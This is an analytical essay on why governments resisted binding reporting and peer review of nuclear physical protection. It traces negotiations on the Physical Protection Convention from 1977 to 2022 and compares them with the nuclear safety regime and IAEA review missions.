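The secrecy argument has three premises. The first is that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can use what they learn about a site. The second is that information given to many governments may reach attackers, some of whom may have contacts in those governments. The third is that judging a site's protection takes the same facts as defeating it. If all three hold, no disclosure can reassure other states without weakening the site.

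If secrecy were the real obstacle to stronger international nuclear security, states would freely disclose anything useless to an attacker and share the rest only with partners they trust. Evidence that states withhold harmless facts, or share quite sensitive ones when it suits them, would contradict this.

Disclosure puts pressure on the people in charge to repair faults and lets others see whether they have done so, but it also saves an attacker time and risk. Whether it helps or hurts depends on which effect is larger. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain why computer specialists distrust secrecy while soldiers rely on it. Part of his answer is that someone attacking software can usually try repeatedly with little effort or risk, and so will soon learn what the defender is hiding. Armed intruders at a plutonium store may get only one attempt, so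 hiding the guards' positions remains useful for much longer than hiding a flaw in a program.

That favours more secrecy for nuclear sites than for software, but not secrecy about every fact concerning a site. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) criticised the habit of withholding anything that could possibly help terrorists. They distinguished two kinds of information that terrorists could use and found conditions under which sharing either kind would improve counterterrorism. For nuclear security, a similar weighing of benefits and risks gives different answers depending on how detailed the information is.

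| Level of disclosure | What other governments learn | What an attacker learns | Does the secrecy argument cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a security law and a regulator exist | Whether the state has the basic legal means | Almost nothing | No |
| That a design basis threat exists, and when the state last revised it | Whether anyone has defined what sites must withstand | Little, though a very old date could suggest neglect | Hardly |
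| Inspection results | Whether the rules work and operators repair faults | A great deal before the repair, much less afterwards | Partly |
| Layout of defences, guard numbers, response times | Whether the site could defeat a particular attack | How to plan that attack | Yes |

The Nuclear Security Governance Experts Group's *Promoting Greater Transparency for Effective Nuclear Security* (2013) supports the first two rows and the last. It is not a neutral source, because it came out of a London workshop of former officials, academics and people from industry, and the workshop's organisers favoured more openness. Its list of clearly sensitive matters includes the detailed protection design, the response force's capability, the exact location of material and threat intelligence. Its list of matters that should not be sensitive includes whether a state has a design basis threat, follows the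 IAEA's recommendations, invites peer reviews and requires operators to account for their material. Neither list includes inspection results.

Inspection results are also the information in which the interests of other governments and attackers overlap most. Suppose an inspector finds that a camera covers only half of a fence. A report published the next day would show an intruder where to climb. If the report came out a year after the repair, it would be of little use to him, although it would still reveal how the regulator tests and what mistakes this operator tends to make. A national total that names no sites, such as two failures in ten inspections, both repaired, would show other governments that the regulator finds and corrects faults. In a country with only one site, however, readers would know where the failures occurred.

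To get round this, Podvig proposed what he called an information barrier. Police and intelligence agencies from different countries would agree on a model threat, and technical experts would derive minimum protection measures from it. A state would then confirm that it met the minimum, without giving details or revealing whether it had gone further. He concedes that states' own threat assessments should stay secret, so the model threat would serve as a common minimum.

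The proposal answers the objection that any useful report must describe the defences, but it has other weaknesses. Unless someone independent can check it, a bare "yes" reassures only governments that already trust the one giving it. Attackers would learn from a "no" that the state's sites fall below a known standard, so a government with weak sites would be tempted to say yes or stay silent. Attackers who knew the standard would also know the least they had to overcome, though not how far any site exceeded it.

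States do share sensitive information in smaller circles. The Experts Group cites American and Russian work on nuclear security, the Open Skies treaty on observation flights, and the groups of governments that coordinate export controls. Who receives the information matters as much as how detailed it is. A secret passed to one ally may be fairly safe, but one passed to 165 treaty parties is likely to leak, and some governments would regard other parties as the attackers they are guarding against. These risks are a good reason to keep sensitive details out of a worldwide review, but not to reject such a review altogether.

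Swire's later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates hiding information for security from hiding it to win in the market. Governments have a similar competitive motive. According to the Experts Group, they need assurance that others will not use what they report to deny them technology or damage their reputation, and their reports under Resolution 1540 often advertise strengths and keep weaknesses secret. When an official refuses to publish an inspection result, outsiders cannot tell whether the refusal protects the site or the minister.

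How governments report harmless information helps to tell these motives apart. Podvig found in 2011 that reporting under Resolution 1540 had been limited to the state of legislation, and the Experts Group found compliance uneven two years later. If governments are slow to send even a list of laws, which would not help a thief, fear of helping attackers cannot be the main cause, and neglect or lack of staff is a likelier one. Admittedly, no government will show its guard rota to a conference in Vienna. Secrecy could therefore explain a report on security that is shorter than the one on safety and omits many inspection findings, but it does not explain the lack of any regular report.

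### Sovereignty in law and in practice

As a legal claim, sovereignty means that a state alone decides how to protect its nuclear sites and need not justify the decision to others. This does not explain why governments resisted review of security more than review of safety. They have sole responsibility for safety too, yet they accepted questions from each other about their nuclear plants.

A review also takes away less sovereignty than the argument suggests. Parties to the CNS can criticise each other's plants but cannot close them or order repairs. A state mainly loses the freedom to say nothing, which governments have given up on many subjects. The Experts Group points out that states have ceded some sovereignty in other areas where actions on their territory could harm other states. If the risk of harm across borders justifies this for accidents, it should justify it at least as well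 for theft.

The practical claim is stronger. A safety reviewer mainly examines a company and its regulator. But the outcome of an armed attack depends on police, soldiers and intelligence services, so a reviewer would have to judge them as well to assess the whole defence. Most governments do not tell even their own parliaments how many officers could reach a site at night or which extremist groups the intelligence service is following. Defence and interior ministries also have more influence in most cabinets than a nuclear regulator does.

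Safety reviews touch on some of the same services, since parties to the CNS report on their emergency plans, and police and sometimes soldiers would carry out an evacuation. But an evacuation plan, unlike a plan for retaking a captured control room, works better when people know about it.

Cooperation on nuclear security is also harder because it involves many agencies. Podvig notes that intelligence services, police, regulators and operators must work together, and that police and intelligence agencies normally lack a clear channel for exchanging information about nuclear security with other countries. Security regulators had little contact across borders too. The Experts Group describes a December 2012 conference in the United States as the first of its kind for them. By then, regulators had been meeting regularly under the safety treaty for more than a decade. Without a similar network,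 a proposal for security review had few supporters inside governments, and each agency could object for its own reasons.

If the practical claim is right, states should resist review of the response force far more than review of fences, locks and material accounts, which operators run. They should also be readier to accept reviewers at sites where company guards provide most of the security. If states resisted both kinds of review equally, that would suggest that the presence of police and soldiers was an excuse.

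Russia's experience suggests that a government may object less to foreigners on a site than to a permanent duty to let them in. American assistance paid for safer transport of Russian warheads and better protection at warhead stores, including some in operational use, which are among the most sensitive sites in national defence. Podvig links the access Russia allowed directly to the fact that the assistance did not depend on any legally binding obligation, or even on a promise to maintain the improvements. Russia was short of money at the time and could not easily refuse, so the case may not apply elsewhere.

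### The rival explanations

Five other explanations compete with these. Each predicts a different pattern of support and refusal, which can be checked against negotiating records and state practice.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments judge the threat differently | States that see themselves as targets ask for review, and others resist whatever secrets they hold | States that fear nuclear terrorism most also refuse review |
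| Cost | Resistance concentrates on expensive duties and fades when others pay | States refuse cheap duties, such as reporting, or refuse when they have funding |
| Resentment of the military exclusion | States without nuclear weapons refuse new duties unless military stocks come under them too | Nuclear-armed states resist hardest, or an offer to include military stocks changes nothing |
| The IAEA's original mandate | The gap lies in the agency's own work and closes as its members widen its role | The gap persists in duties that governments could carry out without the agency |
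| Operators' interests | Companies support review where one incident would cost them all money | Companies ask for outside review of security and governments refuse it |

#### Different views of the threat

Luongo reported in 2012 that some countries regarded nuclear terrorism as an obsession of developed nations and a problem mainly for states with nuclear weapons. He calls this a misreading, because even a small quantity of badly protected material is dangerous in any country. Some developing countries also suspected that the new attention to security would be used to deny them nuclear technology.

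In the model, such a disagreement is about d. A measure cannot lower a probability below zero, so a government that puts the yearly chance of a theft at 1 in 100,000 will value even perfect protection at no more than $5 million a year, using the invented $500 billion of harm. It would therefore reject the measure at a cost of $30 million, even if it cared about foreign victims as much as its own. Records cannot settle the disagreement, because terrorists have never set off a nuclear explosion and there are too few known thefts of useful quantities to give a rate. A sceptical government and a worried one can therefore both be reasonable. Reactor accidents are rare too, but governments can point to several and to long records of smaller failures.

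#### Cost

Bunn quotes an industry saying, "safeguards don't make kilowatts". Each dollar a manager spends on guards is not spent on production, and security procedures take employees' time from work that might earn them a promotion. Safety costs money as well, but a meltdown destroys the company's own reactor, whereas a plant can run as before after losing a few kilograms of plutonium. An operator therefore bears more of the damage from an accident than from a theft, even without counting harm abroad.

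Cost is a good explanation for the treaty's lack of fixed protection standards, but a weaker one for the lack of a regular report, which would take a few officials some months to write. Governments may still expect a report to become expensive, because admitting a weakness creates pressure to pay for fixing it.

#### Resentment of the military exclusion

Since the security treaty leaves out military material, states without nuclear weapons can object that they would have to answer questions about their few civil sites while the nuclear-armed states' military material, the main danger, escaped scrutiny. The nuclear-armed states usually answer that soldiers guard military material better, but Podvig doubts this. He cites an incident in August 2007, when American airmen mistakenly removed six nuclear warheads from storage at the Minot air base and a bomber flew them to another base. The incident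 showed serious flaws in the handling of even closely guarded weapons. He adds that secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate.

The objection has substance but is limited as an explanation. The CNS also leaves out military reactors, yet states without nuclear weapons accepted it. The resentment can account for the difference only if it is stronger in security than in safety, which it may be, given how much of the weapons-usable material is in military hands.

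#### The IAEA's original mandate

The IAEA's Statute gives it no explicit role in security. According to Luongo, in 2012 the agency could encourage states and offer them incentives, but had no mandate to evaluate how well they followed its security recommendations. That left it poorly placed to lead governments towards a review system.

The IAEA cannot compel states to follow its safety standards either, yet safety still has a review process. Podvig cites Fukushima, where Japan had not properly followed several of the standards before the accident. Under the CNS, governments question each other and the agency only provides the secretariat. The parties to the security treaty could have set up similar meetings without changing the agency's Statute. The agency's mandate probably explains why its security work developed slowly, but it does little to explain why the parties gave themselves no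 reporting duty.

#### Operators' interests

An accident at one nuclear company's reactor can also hurt other companies, because the public does not distinguish carefully between them. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a forerunner of the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Neither body can fine operators, but both can use peer pressure, because few managers want their colleagues to see them as the weakest in the industry.

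A serious attack would damage nuclear companies as much as a serious accident would. Bunn (2009) argued in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism* that a terrorist nuclear explosion would end any chance of persuading governments and utilities to build more reactors, and according to the Lowy Institute commentary, a single incident of either kind puts billions of dollars of investment at risk. In 2005, Bunn urged the industry to create a security body to exchange good practice and conduct voluntary reviews. The World Institute for Nuclear Security opened in Vienna in 2008, but Luongo describes its work as guides, workshops and meetings rather than inspections of members' sites.

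The companies did less for security for several reasons. The Experts Group reports that operators in some countries share security information among themselves but hesitate to share it with foreign companies or their own governments, for fear of new regulations. Some also fear losing their permission to operate in a host country. Fear of publicity affects safety as well as security. The group reports that the operator at Fukushima held back from safety improvements partly because it worried that opponents of nuclear power would treat them as an admission of danger.

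Security is also harder to compare between sites. Safety specialists can count unplanned shutdowns and failed pumps, while a site that nobody has attacked may be well protected or merely lucky. Bunn describes a large European nuclear company whose board had agreed to take security into account in managers' bonuses, but whose security manager had not devised a measure accurate enough to use. The company decided against rewarding managers for avoiding official citations for breaking security rules, because inspectors might make tougher demands if they knew that a manager's bonus depended on them.

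Power companies came together on safety because they lose customers and political support when something goes wrong at another plant. This shared interest is weakest at research institutes and reprocessing plants, which hold the material that would be most dangerous if stolen. These sites do not depend on selling electricity, and many of them belong to governments.

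## What governments refused in the negotiations, and the reasons they gave

Governments have twice considered giving the Physical Protection Convention regular reports and reviews like those under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS). The United States proposed them in 1998 but dropped the proposal in November 1999. Twenty years later, officials preparing a conference on the amended treaty discussed fuller reports, and some of them warned against going as far as the CNS. The gap between the two treaties is therefore deliberate. Papers from the talks show which ideas governments rejected and, less often, why.

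Governments' refusals are better evidence of what they wanted than the reasons they gave. Delegates have motives they prefer not to state, and officials who write up meetings tend to attribute views to "some representatives", which hides whether an objection came from a country with tonnes of plutonium or one with none. The record is more useful where somebody rewrote a proposal to meet an objection. If a government objected that a proposal would expose its secrets, then refused a version that let it keep them, secrecy was at most part of its motive.

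### 1977 to 1979: a treaty for shipments

The IAEA's members agreed on inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that left out physical protection. Experts then began negotiating physical protection standards in 1972, but they settled for recommendations, which the IAEA published in 1975 as INFCIRC/225. George Bunn, an American arms control lawyer who had helped negotiate the treaty, gives this history in *Raising International Standards for Protecting Nuclear Materials from Theft and Sabotage* (2000).

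Governments negotiated the Physical Protection Convention in Vienna between 1977 and 1979. According to George Bunn, some wanted it to apply only to material being transported between countries, and the others accepted that limit for the protection standards. The standards therefore covered only a small share of the world's weapons-usable material, and usually only briefly. Bunn does not name the countries or report their reasons.

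The clauses in the 1979 text on prosecuting and extraditing thieves also applied to material in domestic use and storage. A person who stole plutonium from a laboratory committed an offence under the treaty, but the government had no treaty duty to guard the laboratory. Governments could evidently accept international rules about material on their own territory when the rules dealt with criminals, but they refused a rule about their own guards. This is some evidence for the sovereignty explanation, which predicts such a refusal.

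Cost would explain the same result, since few shipments cross borders and improving every domestic store would have been far more expensive. Need would explain it too, because no government can protect a shipment through several countries without help. Two decades later, experts drawing up principles of physical protection still wrote that the need for cooperation was "particularly evident" in transport across borders (the IAEA's *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials* (2001) includes their text). Without names or recorded reasons, it is impossible to tell which of these mattered most in the talks of the 1970s.

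### 1998 to 1999: the American draft

When the Soviet Union broke up, it left weapons-usable material in poorly guarded buildings, and by the late 1990s investigators had documented several thefts of a kilogram or more. In 1998 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, wrote to other foreign ministers to propose strengthening the treaty, and her department sent them a draft.

The American draft would have required each party to protect civil material at home as well as in transit, at a level at least comparable to INFCIRC/225. If the IAEA later tightened those recommendations, the new edition would have bound only the parties that accepted it. Each party would also have reported to the IAEA on its protection measures at least every five years, and the parties would have met every five years to discuss the reports.

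The drafters had anticipated objections. According to George Bunn, they did not ask for IAEA inspections or visits by foreign experts, and they left military material outside the treaty. They also suggested that national secrecy laws could override requests for specific information. The arrangement was milder than the one in the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS).

In October 1999, shortly before experts from some 40 countries met in Vienna to discuss revising the treaty, Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent them a joint note. The five governments thought it "inopportune" to consider a revision yet. They first wanted studies of how likely nuclear smuggling was and what existing training and assistance had achieved. The other experts agreed to the studies.

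The American delegation then gave up most of its draft. It still wanted the treaty to cover domestic material, but states would only have to give "due consideration" to INFCIRC/225. It dropped the national reports and the conferences to discuss them, and proposed looking for another way for parties to show they were complying with the treaty.

The five governments had some reason to ask how serious the threat was, because countries judged it very differently. George Bunn cites a comparison of what experts from 19 countries told two conferences in 1997. Ten countries reported a possible threat from terrorists trying to acquire material, five reported possible ordinary theft, and five reported possible sabotage. Only Russia and the United States reported all three, and seven countries gave no information. One Japanese expert said his country had no specific measures against insiders. Another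 attributed Japan's relative safety partly to its homogeneous population and to the family registers that make identities easy to confirm.

A different view of the threat does not fully explain the refusal. All five governments belonged to the CNS, which had held its first review meeting that April, so they had no general objection to writing reports for other governments. Secrecy is also a doubtful motive, because the American draft would have let them withhold sensitive details. George Bunn points out that all five held significant amounts of civil plutonium, to which a binding standard would have applied. Sweden is missing from his own list of 12 countries with such plutonium, so its stake was probably smaller. This evidence suggests that cost, or reluctance to accept outside rules for guarding their own plutonium, played a part, but the five governments gave neither as a reason.

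The United States was also asking other countries to accept a minimum standard that it had not publicly accepted for its own material. George Bunn urged it to do so and to invite foreign experts to review its civil sites. Bunn, who had helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, recalled that when allies objected to the treaty's inspections in 1967, the United States volunteered one of its power plants to show that inspectors need not disrupt operations. He believed the offer had helped win the allies over.

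### 2000 to 2001: the experts' list of exclusions

A smaller working group carried out the studies and finished in February 2001. Four researchers at South Korea's atomic energy research institute described the group's papers soon afterwards in *Consideration on Main Issues Related to Amendment for Physical Protection Convention* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2001).

The IAEA's secretariat had analysed confirmed smuggling cases from 1991 to March 2000 for the group and found none that occurred during an official international shipment. The treaty's protection standards applied only to material in such shipments. What little the investigators knew about the origin of the seized material pointed to losses from domestic use and storage, especially at fuel factories and fuel stores.

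The study also supported the governments that saw no urgency. The highly enriched uranium and plutonium in all the reported cases totaled less than the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and the number of cases had recently fallen. Still, the secretariat warned that some incidents could lead to serious ones, and nobody could tell whether small samples came from larger stolen stocks.

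The five European governments, now joined by Spain, put forward their own plan. They accepted that the treaty should cover domestic use, storage and transport, and that each state should have a legal framework and a regulator separate from the promotion of nuclear energy. They also wanted stronger protection for confidential information. INFCIRC/225 would remain advisory, and states could use it as a source of best practice. According to Lee and colleagues, the other delegations broadly agreed with the plan. Governments were thus ready to accept duties concerning their own laws and regulators.

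According to Lee and colleagues, one reason for refusing to make the recommendations in INFCIRC/225 mandatory was that it would then be hard to get all the member states to agree to them. This practical argument about how experts write rules has some force. The previous edition encouraged armed guards, but the latest, published in 1999, did not. George Bunn notes that the British and the Japanese were averse to having armed guards at their sites. If the text had been binding, each such difference would have become a dispute about legal duties, and governments might have weakened the recommendations to avoid it.

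The phrase "due consideration" also caused trouble. In November 2000 the working group asked the American delegation what it meant. The Americans answered in January 2001 that states would have to judge for themselves how to follow the recommendations. They had chosen the phrase to satisfy both the governments that wanted flexibility and those that wanted a duty. Their paper also stressed states' sovereign responsibility for protection and ruled out close examination of existing national systems.

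This did not save the phrase. In May 2001 the full expert meeting recommended drafting a "well defined amendment" and listed what it should leave out. The IAEA paper that passed on the list names no countries and gives no reasons. The exclusions were:

- a requirement to report to the international community on physical protection
- a peer review mechanism
- mandatory application of INFCIRC/225, whether by direct reference or through "due consideration"
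- mandatory international oversight of physical protection
- military material and facilities.

This table follows the main proposals from the American draft to the text that governments adopted.

| | American draft, 1998 | American position, November 1999 | Expert meeting, May 2001 | Amendment, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of domestic material | Binding | Binding | Include | Binding |
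| INFCIRC/225 | Binding minimum | "Due consideration" | Exclude both versions | Unnamed "recommendations" in the preamble |
| National reports | At least every five years | Dropped | Exclude | Laws and regulations only |
| Conferences to discuss the reports | Every five years | Dropped | Not listed | None; conferences on the treaty as a whole |
| Visits by foreign reviewers | Not proposed | Not proposed | Exclude | None |

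Accounts differ slightly on what Washington gave up. Lee and colleagues also list access to sites and rules on military material among the withdrawn American proposals. George Bunn, who cites the draft article by article, found neither in it, and his account of the text is probably more exact. The IAEA's secretariat had separately listed military material as a possible subject for amendment, which may explain the confusion. In both accounts, Washington gave up the reports and the meetings to discuss them.

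The refusal of "due consideration" is the hardest to explain by cost or secrecy, because a state could have met that duty by reading the recommendations and deciding for itself. Four of the five governments behind the 1999 note (Belgium, France, Germany and the United Kingdom) were among eight countries with large plutonium programmes that had agreed, in guidelines, to consider the recommendations in their own practice, as appropriate. A treaty would have turned that promise into a legal obligation. Governments may have expected other parties to eventually ask how they had considered the recommendations and why they had departed from them.

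The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, a government office that took part in the talks, wrote in its annual report that after 18 months the experts had not reached consensus that the treaty should be revised at all (ASNO's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2001)). Some still doubted the need, but none was willing to drop the matter, so the experts recommended drafting an amendment. The list of exclusions was probably a concession to win the doubters' agreement.

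ASNO also recorded the sovereignty argument. Some people saw INFCIRC/225's non-binding status as a strength, given "the very nature of physical protection" and national responsibility for it. ASNO noted that the experts took the substance of their twelve principles from INFCIRC/225 but also drew on the work done for the CNS. They knew how that treaty worked and deliberately left out its reports and reviews.

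### 2001 to 2016: the slow road into force

The IAEA's Board of Governors took up the experts' recommendations on 11 September 2001. Most of the members who spoke supported them. One stressed what the amendment should cover and exclude, and others wanted more study before deciding on any revision. The Board endorsed the twelve principles and welcomed plans for a drafting group.

That group met six times between December 2001 and March 2003 under Denis Flory of France. It sent the Director General a report by consensus but, according to the IAEA, had not agreed on all the provisions. Although the attacks had made nuclear terrorism more urgent, none of the excluded proposals became part of the Amendment.

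Austria and 24 other countries put formal proposals to the parties in July 2004. They included France, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which had called a revision inopportune in 1999, and the United States. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join, nor did any country in Africa or Latin America. A majority of the parties did not ask for a conference until January 2005.

Representatives of 88 states and Euratom met in Vienna from 4 to 8 July 2005 and adopted the Amendment by consensus, although the votes of two-thirds of all the parties would have been enough. Outvoting the reluctant states would have achieved little, because an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so a binding reference to INFCIRC/225 would have applied mostly to countries that already followed it. The new text also excluded the activities of armed forces in war from the treaty and stated that the treaty does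 not authorise attacks on peaceful nuclear sites.

The Amendment could enter into force only after two-thirds of the parties had ratified it. Nicaragua met that threshold on 8 April 2016 as the 102nd state to ratify (HSToday's *CPPNM Amendment Makes Nuclear Facility Protection Legally Binding*), and the Amendment took effect a month later, almost eleven years after its adoption.

The delay was not a sign of opposition to the Amendment, since a country can want a treaty and still take ten years to join it when few voters care about the subject. The United States had started the process in 1998, and the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations reported on the Amendment in September 2008 (*Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2008). But Congress did not pass the necessary criminal laws until 2015, and the government ratified the Amendment that July.

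### 2015: the same argument over safety

Parties to the safety treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), also had to decide whether to accept a stricter binding rule. Switzerland proposed amending Article 18 to require operators to design and build new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases causing long-term contamination outside the site. The same aims would have guided improvements to existing plants.

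At their 2014 review meeting, the parties voted to send the Swiss proposal to a diplomatic conference, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. They could not reach consensus on an amendment and settled for the Vienna Declaration, which had similar aims. The United States was the most prominent opponent of the amendment. Opponents said they shared the Swiss aims but argued that an amendment would take years to enter into force and would meanwhile bind only some parties.

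That argument was convenient for countries with old reactors, which might have needed expensive changes. It was also reasonable, because the security Amendment was nearly ten years old and still not in force when the conference met.

Even four years after a major accident, governments were no more willing to accept a new binding technical rule for safety than for security. In both fields they turned a proposed duty into a statement of principle or a passage in a preamble. This counts against the idea that the safety regime did better because governments cared less about sovereignty in that field.

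Although governments had refused a binding safety standard, the CNS parties undertook in the Vienna Declaration to take its aims into account in their national reports, starting with the 2017 review meeting. Other governments could then ask why a country had not improved an old reactor, even though no treaty required it to. The security experts had excluded both a binding standard and reports, so other governments had no regular occasion to ask similar questions about security.

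### 2019 to 2022: reviewing the treaty but not its parties

More than 100 experts from over 70 countries met twice in 2019 to prepare the first review conference on the amended treaty. Their chairmen, Tomas Bieda of Argentina and Robert Floyd of Australia, summarized the discussions in a paper included in the IAEA's *Report of the Meetings of the Preparatory Committee* (2022).

The chairmen wrote that the review should not be considered "a peer review or an assessment of each Party". That left the question of how to review the treaty's implementation without examining what any country had done. The experts suggested, among other things, short national statements, discussions by topic, and a database of good practices found by IPPAS missions, with the countries' names removed. Even at five to seven minutes each, the voluntary statements would take up most of two days.

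The parties to the Amendment could not rely on the laws they were supposed to send to the IAEA either. By the end of January 2020, only 43 of the 123 parties (about 35 per cent) had sent them, and the submissions varied greatly in form and detail. As with the uneven reporting under Resolution 1540, secrecy cannot explain why governments neglected such a harmless duty.

In July 2019, France circulated a possible outline for fuller submissions. It covered licensing, inspection and enforcement, threat evaluation, contingency plans and transport, and closely resembled the contents page of a report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The entry on cooperation between states included "international Peer reviews ??" (question marks in the original). The chairmen recorded some interest in having the parties voluntarily address a common list of issues, provided that neither the IAEA nor other parties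 would assess the answers.

Some representatives wanted even this handled with caution, to avoid establishing a level of reporting like that under the CNS and the Joint Convention on spent fuel and waste. The chairmen did not record who they were or why they objected. They may have wanted to protect secrets, but a small country with no reactors could equally have objected to the work of writing another long report. The objection shows that governments were considering the safety treaty as a possible model twenty years after the American draft, and that some feared voluntary reports could become an expected duty.

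France and the United Kingdom, which had opposed revising the treaty in 1999, joined Canada and the United States in 2019 in a proposal for making the conference a success. Both still had large civil stocks of plutonium, so their earlier resistance cannot have followed simply from how much they had to protect. The two positions are compatible because the 1999 proposal would have created a binding duty to report, while the French outline of 2019 was voluntary.

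The IAEA had not set aside money for the conference in its regular budget and had to look for donors. The experts disagreed about how to arrange later conferences. One proposal was to set a window of five to seven years for the next, and another was to ask the parties after five years whether they wanted one. The IAEA's lawyers pointed out that the relevant clause was essentially identical to one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties had decided at one conference to hold the next. The text did not prevent regular meetings if a majority wanted them.

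The conference met in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022, a year later than planned. The parties concluded that the amended treaty remained adequate. Another conference is due in 2027, so they now have something closer to a regular meeting on security than they had before 2016.

### What parties told the Vienna survey

In the year before the conference, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, sent a questionnaire to the diplomatic missions of states that had joined the Amendment, and promised not to attribute the answers. The questions covered changes to laws and authorities, assistance, difficulties, benefits and preparations for the conference. Twenty-eight countries from all the inhabited continents replied, about 22 per cent of the 126 parties at the time (Lazarev and Fisher (2022), in *Accession to and Impact of the Amendment to the Convention*).

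The centre grouped the countries by the size of their nuclear activities. The figures below come from the annex, VCDNP's *Full Survey Results* (2022).

| Countries | Number surveyed | Changed their responsible authorities | Hired extra staff | Raised the authority's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear research or fuel facilities | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Nuclear material in research facilities only | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
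| Nuclear power programmes | 12 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Joining thus cost most governments little. The countries that had to spend more were most often those with no such facilities, some of which had to set up an authority or buy equipment. Changing the law took more effort. Nineteen of the 28 finished within three years, several took longer, and five were still working on it. One country had a policy of not ratifying any treaty until it could fully implement it. Such delays help explain why the Amendment took so long to enter into force.

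The low cost of joining the Amendment shows little about what a stronger treaty would have cost. Many of these countries already had physical protection systems when they joined, and the Amendment sets no fixed level of protection for domestic sites. Meeting INFCIRC/225 in full, or preparing for foreign reviewers, could have cost governments much more.

The countries most often named low awareness and poor cooperation between their own agencies as difficulties. They also complained of slow ratification and a shortage of staff, expertise and money. One country without a nuclear programme had trouble getting agencies interested in anything "nuclear". Lazarev and Fisher do not list sovereignty or secrecy among the main difficulties, but their recommendations suggest that cost and secrecy worried some governments. They advised the IAEA to emphasise that a country does not pay for an IPPAS mission,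 and that foreign experts on the team do not compromise its confidential information.

Officials from the national nuclear regulator had pressed for ratification in 23 of the 28 countries, and foreign ministry officials had done so in 18. Only two countries mentioned the interior ministry, and only one mentioned the defence ministry. So the Amendment had few active supporters in the ministries that command the police and the armed forces.

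The survey covered only countries that had joined, so it cannot show why others stayed out. The countries in the sample were probably also more diligent than the average party. Three-quarters of them had sent their laws to the IAEA, compared with 35 per cent of all parties at the start of 2020, though some of the difference may come from laws submitted between then and the survey.

Nearly all the respondents said that periodic review conferences would be useful for sharing experience, identifying gaps in implementation, and discussing new threats and possible adjustments. A government could want such conferences and still agree with the experts of 2019 that nobody should assess its performance.

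## Peer review and publication in practice

Governments kept peer review out of the Physical Protection Convention, but many of them invite it. By the end of 2024, 63 countries had asked the IAEA to send foreign experts to examine how they protect nuclear material, for a total of 108 missions, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025). These visits are a test of the secrecy explanation, because governments would refuse them or confine them to paperwork if it were too dangerous to let foreigners examine a site's protection.

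### How the missions work

The IAEA's missions for safety and security follow much the same steps.

| | OSART (safety) | IRRS (safety) | IPPAS (security) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Operation of a power plant | A country's safety regulator | A country's physical protection |
| Who asks | The government | The government | The government |
| Who comes | Plant specialists from other countries | Senior regulators from other countries | Security specialists from other countries |
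| What they examine | Daily work at the plant | Laws, licensing and inspection | Laws and regulation, then the protection of one or more sites |
| Who receives the report | The government and the operator | The government | The government |
| Publication | After 90 days, unless the government objects | Common, with the government's agreement | The government's choice; most reports stay confidential |
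| Missions so far | More than 200 since 1982 | More than 100 since 2006 | 112 since 1995 |

All three kinds of mission begin with an invitation. Decker and Rauhut (2016) point out in *The Quest for Nuclear Security Standards* that, in both safety and security, the IAEA can only recommend changes and check on them in a follow-up visit. Outside the European Union, where directives require safety reviews, a government can refuse an OSART mission as freely as an IPPAS mission. The compulsory part of the safety regime is the reporting under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS).

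Peer review teams are multinational. In November 2026, experts from China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States spent 16 days at Shin Kori 2, a South Korean reactor (World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026)). Regulators have also reviewed the IAEA's own rules on radiation safety, with a team of ten that included Canadians, Czechs and Brazilians (World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*).

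IPPAS missions have reached 63 countries, about twice as many as operate nuclear power plants, because research reactors and other radioactive material need protection too. But those countries have received fewer than two missions each, on average, in almost three decades, while a party to the CNS answers questions at least every three years.

The pace also seems to have slowed. The IAEA ran six IPPAS missions in 2024. A mission to Pakistan that ended in October 2026 was the 112th, according to Rediff's *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026). If that count uses the same method as the total for the end of 2024, the agency completed only four missions in the next 21 months. A shortage of money may be one reason. In March 2026 the European Union complained in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026) of a "significant funding shortfall" in some of the agency's security work,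 though it did not say which. Governments may also have sent fewer invitations.

### One country, reviewed for safety and for security

Pakistan's nuclear regulator has hosted both an IRRS mission and an IPPAS mission, which makes it possible to compare what the public learned from each.

After the safety mission, the IAEA announced that the regulator should, among other things, look for more ways to involve the public in its decisions and match its effort more closely to the size of each risk. The final report was due to reach the government about three months later.

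The security mission ran from 28 September to 9 October 2026. A former head of Morocco's nuclear regulator led a team of seven, with experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia and two IAEA staff members. They reviewed Pakistan's laws and regulations and visited one site. The IAEA then announced that Pakistan had a "robust nuclear security regime" that was properly implemented at the site. It said the team had found good practices and made recommendations, but did not say what the recommendations were.

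If the security team advised moving a camera, the IAEA had good reason not to publish that. But the team also reviewed legislation, and advice to give a regulator more inspectors or clearer powers would hardly help an attacker. The agency published such advice after the safety mission. Unless every security recommendation concerned the site's defences, the IAEA withheld more than it needed to protect the site.

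Rediff's headline was misleading, because the mission did not examine Pakistan's nuclear weapons or the material for them. It visited Karachi's oldest nuclear power plant, which closed in 2021 but still stores spent fuel. Pakistan also has working power reactors, and its most dangerous material is in its weapons programme. A good result at a closed plant is weak evidence of good protection elsewhere. Governments agree the scope of an IPPAS mission with the IAEA in advance, so they can leave out anything they do not want foreigners to see.

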